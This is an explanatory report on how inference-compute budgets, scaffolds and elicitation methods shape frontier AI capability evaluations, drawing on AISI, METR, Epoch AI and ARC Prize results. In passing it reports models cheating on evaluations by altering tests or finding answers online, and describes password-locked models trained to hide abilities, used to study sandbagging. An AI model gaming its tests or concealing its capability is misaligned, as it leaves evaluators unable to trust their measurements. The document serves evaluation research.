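Extra inference compute can go into longer reasoning before each answer, parallel attempts, or a longer agent run, in which the model takes more actions, sees the results and corrects its mistakes. An evaluation can set a high limit on one of these and a low limit on another. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) is mostly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They allowed 16,000 tokens of reasoning per model call, but between 5 million and 30 million tokens for a whole run, depending on the test. The models couldn't take in that much text at once, so the researchers replaced the earlier part of a run with a summary whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens.

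With enough chips, a hundred parallel attempts take little longer than one. But an agent has to take its actions in sequence, so spending more does much less to shorten a long run. McFadyen and colleagues also found that splitting a fixed number of tokens among several attempts helped most on questions that models answered without tools, and least on tasks such as programming, where the agent works in an environment that keeps its earlier changes. A likely reason is that each new attempt has to repeat the groundwork.

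### Reading a performance curve

A performance curve shows the share of runs that have produced a correct answer within a given number of tokens. Evaluators can get the whole curve from one set of long runs by checking how many tokens each run had used when it succeeded. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, does this with dollars as well as tokens. Its agents didn't know their budgets. An agent that knows its budget may pace itself, so its first $100 of work under a $500 limit may differ from what it would do with only $100.

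The curves in McFadyen and colleagues' paper can never fall, because a run counts as correct once any of its submissions is correct. This applies even to runs in which the model never learned whether it was right and later replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission in those runs, scores fell on most tests. The curves therefore describe what a user with a reliable checker could get.

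AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the tokens raised the success rate by about the same amount. The success rate therefore forms a straight line when tokens are plotted on a logarithmic scale, and each further percentage point takes more tokens than the last. The line has to flatten before it reaches 100%, and may flatten much earlier.

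McFadyen and colleagues measured how much each of six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 gained when the token budget was raised above the usual limit. The last column gives each gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens, calculated from the study's averages.

| Test | Usual limit | Larger limit | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
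| TerminalBench (tasks at a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The paper concludes that both software tests have little room for improvement beyond their usual limits. The figures support this for SWE-Bench Pro, but TerminalBench's gain is small mainly because its budget rose by only 37%. TerminalBench's rate of improvement is close to FrontierMath's, although a rate measured over such a small increase is uncertain. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens.

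A plateau is the part of a curve where more tokens bring little or no improvement. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as flat if its last doubling of tokens adds less than 0.3 points, a rate of one point per tenfold increase. On small tests, very few runs determine whether a curve meets this threshold. FrontierMath had 12 problems with five runs each, so one success during the last doubling adds 1.7 points, and the curve counts as flat only if there were none. Even if the 60 runs were independent, seeing no such successes would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 5% of runs succeeding during that doubling.

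A plateau can also disappear when the setup changes. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Opus 4 stopped improving within the tested range when it received no feedback, but was still improving at 5 million tokens when it was told whether each submission was correct. Time limits, action limits and poor summaries of earlier work can also flatten a curve. A plateau shows that more spending of the same kind, in the same setup, brought little over the range tested, but a better scaffold or fresh attempts could still bring gains. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the score is a lower bound on what the model would score with a larger budget.

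### Cyber tasks at different token budgets

AISI's cybersecurity tests cover some of the largest budgets. They use short, separate challenges and a longer exercise called The Last Ones, in which an agent works through 32 steps on a simulated company network. The table combines results from the joint study with Irregular, the later analysis by McFadyen and colleagues, and *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's report on the longer exercise.

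| Study and test | Models | Largest budget | Result | Still improving at the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI and Irregular, short challenges | Released before and during November 2025 | 50 million tokens | About 8% of AISI's tasks solved only between 10 and 50 million | Newer models yes; older models gained less |
| McFadyen and colleagues, 71 short challenges | Ten, April 2025 to April 2026 | 50 million | Newer models solved more and harder tasks | All ten |
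| *Measuring AI Agents' Progress*, The Last Ones | Seven, August 2024 to February 2026 | 100 million | Gains of up to 59% from 10 to 100 million | No plateau observed |
| McFadyen and colleagues, The Last Ones | Five, September 2025 to April 2026 | 100 million | Mythos Preview completed a high share of the steps | Three of five |

Of the five models in the last row, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview had stopped improving with more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet stopped because it had reached the limit of its ability, and Mythos Preview because it had already completed most of the exercise. AISI had earlier reported that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, but it tested an older version of the model.

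A larger budget also raises estimates of how long a task a model can complete. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the time horizon of the best models on short cyber challenges. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. The horizon was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For models from the past year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

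Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that when a task takes a person twice as long, the minimum number of tokens any agent needed is about 1.6 to 2 times as high. Twenty times as many tokens lengthened the horizon only sevenfold, though at that rate it should have grown at least twentyfold if tokens were the only obstacle. Agents may also fail long tasks for other reasons, or the challenges may be too short to measure the full increase.

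AISI still uses the limit of 2.5 million tokens for its regular comparisons. Without it, models succeed so often that their horizons cannot be calculated. The limit is reasonable for ranking models on equal terms, but it gives a poor estimate of the most any of them could do.

### Two or five of 68 open problems

In September 2026, Epoch AI published a set of mathematical problems on which the budget made a visible difference. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) describes 68 conjectures posed or popularised by Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing such problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty. An agent had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, and a program checked the result. A wrong proof has almost no chance of passing, so someone making many attempts can keep whichever one is accepted.

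Five models each had one attempt per problem, limited to $300 of spending or 72 hours of work. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the others solved none. Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra. The model solved five problems across all of them, at a total cost of over $220,000.

The increase from two to five solutions doesn't isolate the effect of money. The extra attempts had larger budgets, but they also varied the agent's setup and gave some problems more tries than others. For these reasons, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says the five solutions are not a benchmark score.

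A pricing mistake makes it possible to separate some of these effects. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI tracked spending using an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Unsuccessful attempts that appeared to reach the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Another attempt solved a third problem, number 1 on Bloom's website, for $405. Adamczewski and Bloom left this solution out of the score because its cost exceeded the limit.

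We can use the published cost of each solution to calculate how many problems Astra would have solved under different spending limits. The right-hand column includes the extra attempts, which used varied setups.

| Limit per attempt | Solved with one attempt per problem | Solved across all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | 2 | 2 |
| About $550 | 3 | 4 |
| Higher | Not reported | 5 |

More attempts didn't increase the number of problems solved within $300, because all the solutions within that limit were to the same two problems. One of three attempts solved problem 548 for $363, although the original attempt had failed after spending about $550. A larger budget per run can't explain that success, so it must have come from either chance or a change in the agent's setup. Problem 571 was also solved in only one of three attempts, for $617, which was more than any original attempt had spent.

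These counts assume that Astra would have done the same work under a different limit. That is doubtful, because the agent had a tool that showed its remaining budget. When it had really spent $300, the tool showed about $140 still available. The effect of the setup is also unknown. Adamczewski and Bloom note that two features of their agent, a more elaborate scaffold and a library of mathematics papers, had made no difference on another set of open conjectures. That doesn't show that the changes they made here also made no difference.

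Epoch AI completed 172 attempts on 56 of the unsolved problems, two to five on each, and none succeeded. A few more attempts of the same kind would therefore be unlikely to solve many of them. The failures are weaker evidence about other systems and larger budgets. Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), reports that people and AI systems had solved a combined total of 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI.

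### Comparing enhancements at equal cost

When an enhancement uses more inference compute, its gain may come only from the extra compute. On the programming test HumanEval, the LATS scaffold used about 80 times as much compute as a plain prompt, but Davidson and colleagues calculated its gain against basic few-shot prompting. A fairer comparison would give the plain model 80 attempts and a way to check its programs.

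Suppose a plain model always solves 30 of 100 tasks, never solves another 30, and has a one-in-four chance per attempt on each of the remaining 40. A single attempt at each task solves 40 on average. A scaffold that solves 60 but costs 80 times as much is the worse choice at that budget, because 80 plain attempts at each task with a perfect checker would almost certainly solve 70. If the scaffold solved 75, at least five of those would be tasks the plain model never solves, however many attempts it makes.

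The scaffold and the plain attempts should have the same checker. If the scaffold can run a set of tests on its programs, those tests should also be available for checking the plain attempts. Where nobody can check the answers, 80 attempts may be worth much less, and the scaffold should be compared with the best plain alternative at the same cost, such as a majority vote or longer reasoning. One-time costs should be divided by the expected number of answers. Fine-tuning that costs $1,000 adds $10 to each of a hundred answers but a tenth of a cent to each of a million.

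*AgentXploit* (2026) compares Codex, at two token limits, with a scaffold that looks for security weaknesses in AI agents. The scaffold succeeded on 59.3% of tasks. Codex succeeded on 38.4% under its default limit and 46.3% under a limit matching the scaffold's. The larger budget therefore accounted for about 8 of the 21 points between them. The remaining 13 may still overstate the scaffold's advantage, because its own developers ran the test and Codex's score was for a single attempt at each task. Codex might have scored higher with the same number of tokens if it had made several attempts with a checker.

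### Whose money, and at what price?

Large token budgets can be cheap. In the study with Irregular, AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress* reports that raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens required no particular technical skill from the operator. An evaluation that stops at 2.5 million tokens can therefore underestimate what someone with modest means and a suitable scaffold could achieve.

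At $10 per task, a company with a million routine tasks would pay $10 million, so it needs to know the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI and Irregular found that this cost falls at first as the spending limit rises, then increases as failing runs use more tokens. They suggest that evaluators set the limit where the cost per success is lowest, to avoid overspending. That limit suits the company, but it can be too low for estimating the most a model could do for a group that badly wants one result.

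With a $300 limit, the single attempts on the Erdős problems would have cost about $20,000 and solved two, or $10,000 per solved problem. At the real limit of about $550, they cost roughly $37,000 and solved three, or about $12,000 each. The higher limit cost more per solution but raised the maximum number solved. Someone who looked only at the successful runs would badly underestimate the budget required, because the 14 runs that produced a solution cost about $4,600 of the $220,000 total, and the rest went on failed attempts.

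Falling prices raise the maximum for a fixed budget even if the model doesn't change. If the price per token halves, the same money buys twice as many tokens, which adds about 3 points on a curve that rises 10 points with each tenfold increase in tokens. New models can have a larger effect. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved a harder simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had no human defenders. GPT-6 Astra had a median cost of $429 and a median time of 42.6 hours, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

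Someone with $200 could therefore pay for a typical successful run with the newer model but not with the older one. The newer model raises the most that a person who can choose between the two could do with $200, although GPT-6 Astra's own maximum at that limit stays the same. An estimate of what people could do with $200 has to change whenever a new model or a lower price becomes available to them.

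## How is a model's full capability elicited directly?

In 2024, METR (formerly ARC Evals), a research organisation that tests advanced models, published guidelines for eliciting capability directly. They are meant to produce a score that represents what a model could do with a plausible amount of further enhancement, without evaluators having to do all of that enhancement themselves.

Evaluators who follow the guidelines need two sets of tasks. They can study the development tasks as closely as they like while they improve the system. They save the test tasks, also called held-out tasks, for the end, so that the final score measures how well the system handles problems nobody tuned it for. The work has four stages.

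1. Evaluators fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal over many steps (METR calls this last ability agency). They then put the model in the best available scaffold. At a minimum, it must let the model reason in writing, run commands on a computer and see the results, and keep track of a task too long to fit in the text it can take in at once.
2. They run the system on the development tasks, identify the most important causes of failure, fix what they can through training or a better scaffold, and run it again.
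3. They run the finished system on the test tasks and read every run that fell short of the best possible score to find out why.
4. They report the results and any warning signs, and declare that they stand by the estimate.

The second stage could go on indefinitely, so the guidelines include a stopping rule. Evaluators must first deal with every failure that is easy to fix. They can then stop once they have addressed all the remaining major types of failure, or once they have addressed the five biggest and new types keep appearing.

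### Three kinds of failure

The guidelines divide failures by how easily someone could remove them.

| Kind of failure | Example | On development tasks | On test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The scaffold cuts off part of the instructions | Fix it | Fix it and rerun the task, patch the run and let it continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Try to remove it through training or a better scaffold | Count it as a failure |
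| Tradeoff | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix at least the five most important types, or decide to treat them as spurious | Count it as a failure, unless the evaluators chose to treat it as spurious |

A spurious failure is little evidence of what the model can do, and one small fix removes it on almost any task. Refusals count as spurious because a little fine-tuning would probably remove them. A real failure has no obvious fix. A tradeoff is a failure that is easy to fix on one task, but the same fix may hurt performance on others. For example, an agent that checks its work less will save tokens on one task but miss errors on another.

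Some spurious failures come from a model's habits. METR suggests recognising them by whether an attentive person with no specialist knowledge can spot and correct them, and whether they recur in the same direction. For example, always assuming that a task should be easier than it is would be a spurious failure, whereas sometimes overestimating and sometimes underestimating how many tokens a plan will use would be a real one.

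How evaluators treat tradeoffs can change the estimate a great deal. Suppose a system completes 40 of 100 test tasks, and its 60 failures are 10 spurious ones, 35 real ones and 15 tradeoffs. Counting the spurious failures as successes raises the score to 50, and counting the tradeoffs too raises it to 65. The guidelines allow evaluators to use either score.

At the end, evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, so another team would be unlikely to do much better on the test tasks. They also declare that any safety margin they used to allow for capability that testing may have missed is large enough. METR accepts that if another team tried 100 strategies, one of them might bring large gains within a week, so evaluators only have to vouch that no known approach would predictably do so. METR recommends checking the declarations later, for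 example by having another team try to beat the result.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulation should ask for more than this by requiring developers to justify the assumption that their elicitation was adequate, and to halt development if the justification is insufficient. An evaluator who has tried very little may honestly know of no easy improvement, but having to give reasons would at least show how hard the evaluator had looked. Barnett and Thiergart concede that many of the assumptions behind evaluations cannot currently be well justified.

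METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". When it published them, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or tested whether failures fall into these three groups.

### Current practice

METR still follows the outline of the guidelines. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Staff use a small development set to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then run the system six times on each task in a larger test set, check whether it had enough tokens, and look for runs in which the model cheated.

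This description doesn't mention fine-tuning or closing declarations. Leaving out fine-tuning is reasonable for a public model that its developer has already trained to act as an agent, but it makes the score a weaker guide to what a group that has the model's weights could do.

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises a checklist for finding out which techniques work, so that researchers can reuse what they learn, whereas METR's guidelines are meant to produce one score for a model. Researchers following the protocol establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a small pilot study. They keep test material out of the development data, and they report techniques that failed as well as those that helped. AISI describes elicitation as partly a craft, and says that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks.

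The two documents overlap on much of the practical work. AISI's checklist also includes finding and fixing "egregious failures", making sure the model has suitable tools, and trying every prompting technique that could help. Unlike METR's three classes, it covers how much skill, specialist knowledge and computing power different attackers would have.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes emerging practice among the industry body's member companies. It says that elicitation should match what relevant attackers could realistically achieve. Developers keep versions of a model that rarely refuse, because attackers may be able to get round refusals, and sometimes fine-tune these versions further for the dangerous skill being tested. They also work with the model's post-training teams, who know which techniques suit it.

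The Forum sorts limitations into three groups much like METR's, except that its middle group contains limitations that a particular attacker might overcome in a particular setting. METR's middle group contains tradeoffs, which are failures whose fix may not work across tasks. The Forum's version suggests that evaluators should fix a tradeoff when estimating what an attacker who needs to complete only one task could do, since that attacker doesn't care whether the fix would harm performance on other tasks. When estimating how well a general-purpose agent would work, evaluators should leave the tradeoff in place unless they find a fix that works more widely.

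### Interactions are already in the score

An evaluator who tests a system with several enhancements gets a combined score that already reflects any overlap, synergy or conflict between them, and so doesn't need to assume that they are independent. Testing this way also gives a usable result for agent tasks that have no CEG.

This advantage applies only to combinations the evaluator has tested. To learn what one more tool would add to the finished system, the evaluator must either test the system with that tool or rely again on assumptions about how gains combine.

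METR's scoring rules allow evaluators to count a spurious failure as a success without rerunning the task, which assumes that the model would have completed the rest of it. An agent that stopped at step 3 because of a formatting error might have made a real mistake at step 10. Evaluators can test the assumption by fixing the error and rerunning the task.

### Labour, access and time

METR's example protocol, which accompanies the guidelines, was designed for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. It recommends a compute budget for each task of at least twice the cost of paying a person to do it. For a 32-hour task at $100 an hour, each run would get at least $6,400, and six runs could cost $38,400.

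Much of the labour is reading, because someone has to work out why each imperfect run failed, and an agent's record of a long task can be very long. METR's introduction to its evaluation resources says that a month may be enough for an experienced team that is already set up, but that finding and correcting failures at test time could take a lot of work.

Even METR's current, lighter process usually takes at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 test runs should finish in about a day, but the software that runs them breaks, and some tasks need repair. The work may also be getting harder, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming more difficult to measure.

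Outside evaluators also depend on the developer for access. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the model's unedited written reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex scaffold, and a version of the model without its usual safeguards. In return for sensitive information, METR gave OpenAI's communications and legal staff the right to review and approve the published account. An evaluator with only the public product might have mistaken refusals for a lack of ability and would have had less evidence about why runs failed.

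### Searching without trying everything

Suppose evaluators have four prompts, three scaffolds, three levels of reasoning effort and two sets of tools. That makes 72 combinations. Trying each once on 195 development tasks would take 14,040 runs.

The simplest shortcut is to settle one choice at a time. Evaluators compare the four prompts, keep the best, try the other two scaffolds with it, and continue through the list. This takes nine configurations and 1,755 runs, but it can miss enhancements that help only in combination. Going through the list again from the resulting configuration, or trying a few pairs that seem likely to work together, reduces that risk.

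Evaluators can also test many configurations briefly and drop the weakest. They could run all 72 on 20 tasks each, then run the best eight on all 195 tasks, for a total of 3,000 runs. The best configuration may be dropped in the first round, because a score on 20 tasks has a typical chance error of about 11 percentage points when the true success rate is near 38%.

Under METR's guidelines, evaluators use an agent's failures to choose which changes to try. If the agent keeps submitting answers it hasn't checked, for example, they can tell it how many tokens remain and remind it to check. This takes far fewer runs than testing dozens of unrelated changes. However, people tend to notice the problems they know how to fix, so they may never consider a completely different approach.

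Earlier research can narrow the search too. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of models that researchers trained to hide abilities unless given a password, advises evaluators to fine-tune if possible. If they can't, it suggests combining prompting techniques, such as giving solved examples and writing the beginning of the model's answer. The best choice can still differ between models. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) mentions preliminary measurements in which Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe, which proposes several actions and rates them before choosing one.

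Evaluators can also have a language model write and revise the prompts. A program can then test hundreds of versions with little effort, which makes it more likely to find a good prompt but also more likely to find one that scored well by chance.

### The best of twenty scores

Suppose evaluators try 20 configurations on 195 independent tasks, and each configuration has a 38% chance of success on each task. The standard error of each score is √(0.38 × 0.62 / 195), or about 3.5 percentage points. Some configurations will score above 38% by luck, and the evaluators will pick the one that scores highest.

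The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The expected top score is therefore about 38 + 1.87 × 3.5, or 44.5%. Noise alone makes the top-scoring configuration look about 6.5 points better than it is. The table shows how this error, called selection bias, depends on the number of configurations and tasks.

| Equally good configurations | Expected excess with 195 tasks | Expected excess with 1,000 tasks |
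|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 points | 0.9 points |
| 5 | 4.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 20 | 6.5 points | 2.9 points |
| 100 | 8.7 points | 3.8 points |

These figures assume that chance affects each configuration's score independently. If all 20 attempt the same tasks, an unusually easy set will raise all their scores without favouring any one of them. With a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, the expected excess for 20 configurations falls from 6.5 points to 4.6. The problem also occurs in practice, as the top score in Liu's experiment with 32 combinations fell when Liu repeated the runs.

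Evaluators can correct the error with a fresh test set. They choose the winner, stop changing it, and run it on tasks that weren't used to choose it. Its good luck on the first tasks doesn't carry over to the new ones, so its expected score is 38% again. The new score still has random error, but is about as likely to be too low as too high.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls the failure to use separate data for tuning and final scoring one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union, and its guidance builds on a draft announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from NIST, the US standards agency. The guidance recommends dividing a benchmark into three parts: two to five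 tasks for early exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final score. Evaluators should also record the settings they tried and discarded, so that readers can tell how many alternatives the winning score beat.

On a small benchmark, that division leaves few tasks for the final score. A quarter of 195 tasks is about 49, which gives a typical chance error of about 7 points. If the true rate is 38%, the final score could easily fall anywhere between 24% and 52%. Running each task several times reduces the effect of luck in individual runs but can't make up for having too few different tasks. According to the guidance, its percentages are a rule of thumb, and the number of tasks in the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more than their share.

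A test set is no longer held-out once evaluators use it to make choices. If they change the prompt after a disappointing result and test again on the same tasks, they are selecting on the test set. Repeating a test until the result looks right has a similar effect. METR's protocol lets evaluators rerun all the tasks until they are 95% confident that a model is below a danger threshold, but it requires them to correct statistically for stopping at a favourable moment.

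Tasks that played no part in developing or training an agent can still be unrepresentative. METR (2024) tested agents built on GPT-4 on such tasks, but it had chosen ones whose difficulty seemed right for its current agents. METR later acknowledged that this choice may have made the gains from enhancements look larger than they would on other tasks.

A fresh test set also can't ensure that the evaluators picked the best configuration. Suppose one of the 20 succeeds 42% of the time and the others 38%. With 195 development tasks and independent errors, the better one would score highest only about 27% of the time. The chosen configuration's score on fresh tasks would then average about 39%, which is a fair estimate of its own success rate but three points below that of the best configuration. More development tasks would help the evaluators find the best one.

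### Spurious failures left in place

Selection bias makes a model look more capable than it is, while uncorrected spurious failures make it look less capable. Suppose a model completes 74 of 195 tasks, or 38%, but a faulty tool caused 30 of its failures. If the model would have completed half of those 30 tasks with a working tool, its score should have been 89 out of 195, or 46%. Repeating the test with the same faulty tool would reduce random error but would not correct this underestimate.

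Evaluators find these errors by reading what the agent did. When METR tested the developers' own scaffolds in 2026, its researcher read the runs on tasks where those scaffolds did much worse than METR's. The scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, so the researcher rescored them. Claude Opus 4.5's results with Claude Code had also not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, so the researcher repeated the measurement with 32 million, and the estimate barely changed.

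The percentage of tasks completed would not have revealed the scoring error. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes AISI's growing use of transcripts and makes a related point about under-elicitation, which is that a pass rate alone does not show whether more engineering would let the model complete more tasks, or how much each extra unit of effort would gain.

Some patterns in the scores are still useful warnings. METR advises evaluators to be suspicious if a model often fails easy tasks or if repeated runs of one task give very different scores. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks suggests that the evaluators have tuned the system too closely to the development tasks. The international network recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores, because a company that hosts a model may be running a degraded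 version.

Correcting failures can push the score too high. Suppose every run has a 38% chance of success, and the evaluators wrongly decide that half the failures are spurious. They make a change that has no effect and rerun only those tasks. This gives 31% of the tasks a second chance, and the score rises to about 50%. Rerunning every task after a fix, including those the system had completed, avoids this bias.

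Successes can also be spurious, because a model may find the answers online or alter the tests that are supposed to check its work. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such cheating, which it found more often than in any other public model it had tested with ReAct. Evaluators who want a model to look safe could wrongly dismiss successes as spurious. The 2024 guidelines therefore allow evaluators to alter and rerun a task because of spurious successes only if there is a clear bug, or if people now find the task significantly easier than they did originally.

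METR also suggests testing the whole procedure on a model trained to appear less capable unless it receives a password. The evaluators elicit the model's capability without the password, then compare its score with the score it gets with the password. The score with the password gives them a known level of ability that their elicitation should reach, which they lack for an ordinary model. *The Elicitation Game* uses such models to compare individual techniques.

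## What have direct elicitation efforts found?

Some elicitation efforts have multiplied a model's score, while others took far more work and barely changed it. Each gain is measured against a particular starting setup. These setups ranged from a model given almost no help to one that its developer had already trained extensively for the kind of work being tested.

### METR's GPT-4 agents

In 2024, METR described a series of agents it had built on GPT-4 to estimate how much capability modest further work could add to a model after an evaluation. It tested them on 195 tasks in 12 groups, including programming puzzles, server repairs and difficult science questions. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. Scores had levelled off by that point.

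| Agent | Tasks completed (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 before OpenAI's post-training, basic scaffold | 5% (±2) |
| GPT-4 after OpenAI's post-training up to June 2023, basic scaffold | 30% (±6) |
| The same model with METR's tools, prompts and reward model | 38% (±6) |

The basic scaffold let the model run only commands and Python code. METR added tools for editing files, viewing images and browsing, and rewrote the prompts. It also trained a reward model on 8,947 human ratings of possible actions. At each step the agent proposed eight actions and took the one the reward model rated highest, which roughly doubled the tokens used per step.

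OpenAI's post-training raised the score about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 did in METR's best agent. METR's own additions raised it by 8 points, which was not statistically significant. If the errors in the last two scores were independent, the interval for the gain would run from about zero to 17 points, though it should be somewhat narrower because both agents attempted the same tasks. The result is therefore compatible with no improvement or with one that raised the success rate by half.

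METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. It still expected substantial room for improvement, and gave reasons why its estimates could be too high or too low.

These figures could be too high because of how METR chose the tasks. It picked tasks of suitable difficulty, and it kept some groups of tasks only if an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo had solved at least one task in the group. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the original model, so that model could probably have scored higher than 5%, which makes the gain from OpenAI's training look bigger.

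METR's figures could be too low because it left out several obvious techniques, such as training the agent on human demonstrations. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, and a group with access to the weights might have improved performance much more. The tasks also had little to do with dangerous abilities. Question answering and reasoning made up about 60% of the total weight, and cybersecurity made up 2%. OpenAI had probably done less to improve the model's performance on dangerous tasks, so more easy gains might remain on those tasks.

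METR also tried AutoGPT and a publicly available version of ReAct with the same model. Both did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold. An evaluator who had used either as the baseline would have reported a larger gain for the same finished agent.

### Specialised scaffolds and general ones

By 2026, the developers of leading models had their own scaffolds for software work, and sceptics asked whether METR's general-purpose scaffolds were limiting models' performance. In February 2026, METR compared the two kinds of scaffold by the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and in OpenAI's Codex.

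To see how much chance could affect the results, METR used bootstrapping, which repeats the calculation on many random resamplings of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe, METR's scaffold, in 14.5%. The second result somewhat favors Triframe, but the difference is only about one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

These percentages show how often each scaffold won, but not by how much. The comparison found no clear advantage for the specialised scaffolds, but it did not show that all the scaffolds are equally good. METR's researcher used existing versions of Claude Code and Codex with small changes, and thought a little more work, such as prompting the agent not to give up early, might bring moderate gains. A version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might also have done better, though the researcher doubted it would more than double the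 time horizon.

One likely reason for the result is that Claude Code and Codex usually work with a person who checks in occasionally, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run with a short report offering to do more, even though there was no user to respond. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor but still submitted it.

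On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Code scored 9.5 points higher than another scaffold with the same model. That doesn't conflict with METR's finding, because the test used different tasks and compared Claude Code with a different scaffold than METR did. METR's finding applies to its own scaffolds and tasks, although its less formal checks with several earlier models had similar results.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

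A comparison from September 2026 found a much larger effect on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all of the games, and a model's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses, or scaffolds, each run at six levels of reasoning effort. The standard harness carries forward whatever notes the model writes. The other, called Provider Adapter, uses features OpenAI designed for its models to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense the history when it gets too long.

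| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The widely reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best for each harness, at different levels of effort. Picking the best of six scores hardly matters, because all the Provider Adapter scores are within about 3 points of one another. Higher spending doesn't explain the gap either, since the best Provider Adapter run cost about $19,000 and the best standard run cost $26,000.

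With the standard harness, the model did worse at low reasoning effort than with reasoning switched off. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning puts more of its thinking into the visible notes, which the harness keeps, but ARC Prize's scores don't test this explanation.

OpenAI had already looked into the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see only its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much.

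OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra support OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI reports only the combined gain from the two settings, so its result doesn't show how much each contributed or whether their effects overlap.

Other companies report similar gains with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. According to the TNW article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a harness built by Nvidia took the model from a score of 30.2% to clearing every level. Strands Agents, which makes open-source agent software, claims a score of 99.95% with its own harness. These results are weaker evidence than ARC Prize's, because a company promoting a harness can adapt it to the games, and Strands Agents may not have used the same games as the official test.

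The article also corrects a common comparison, which TNW itself had published. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, and the increase from 62.7% to 99.9% came from changing it.

### Why one difference was small and the other large

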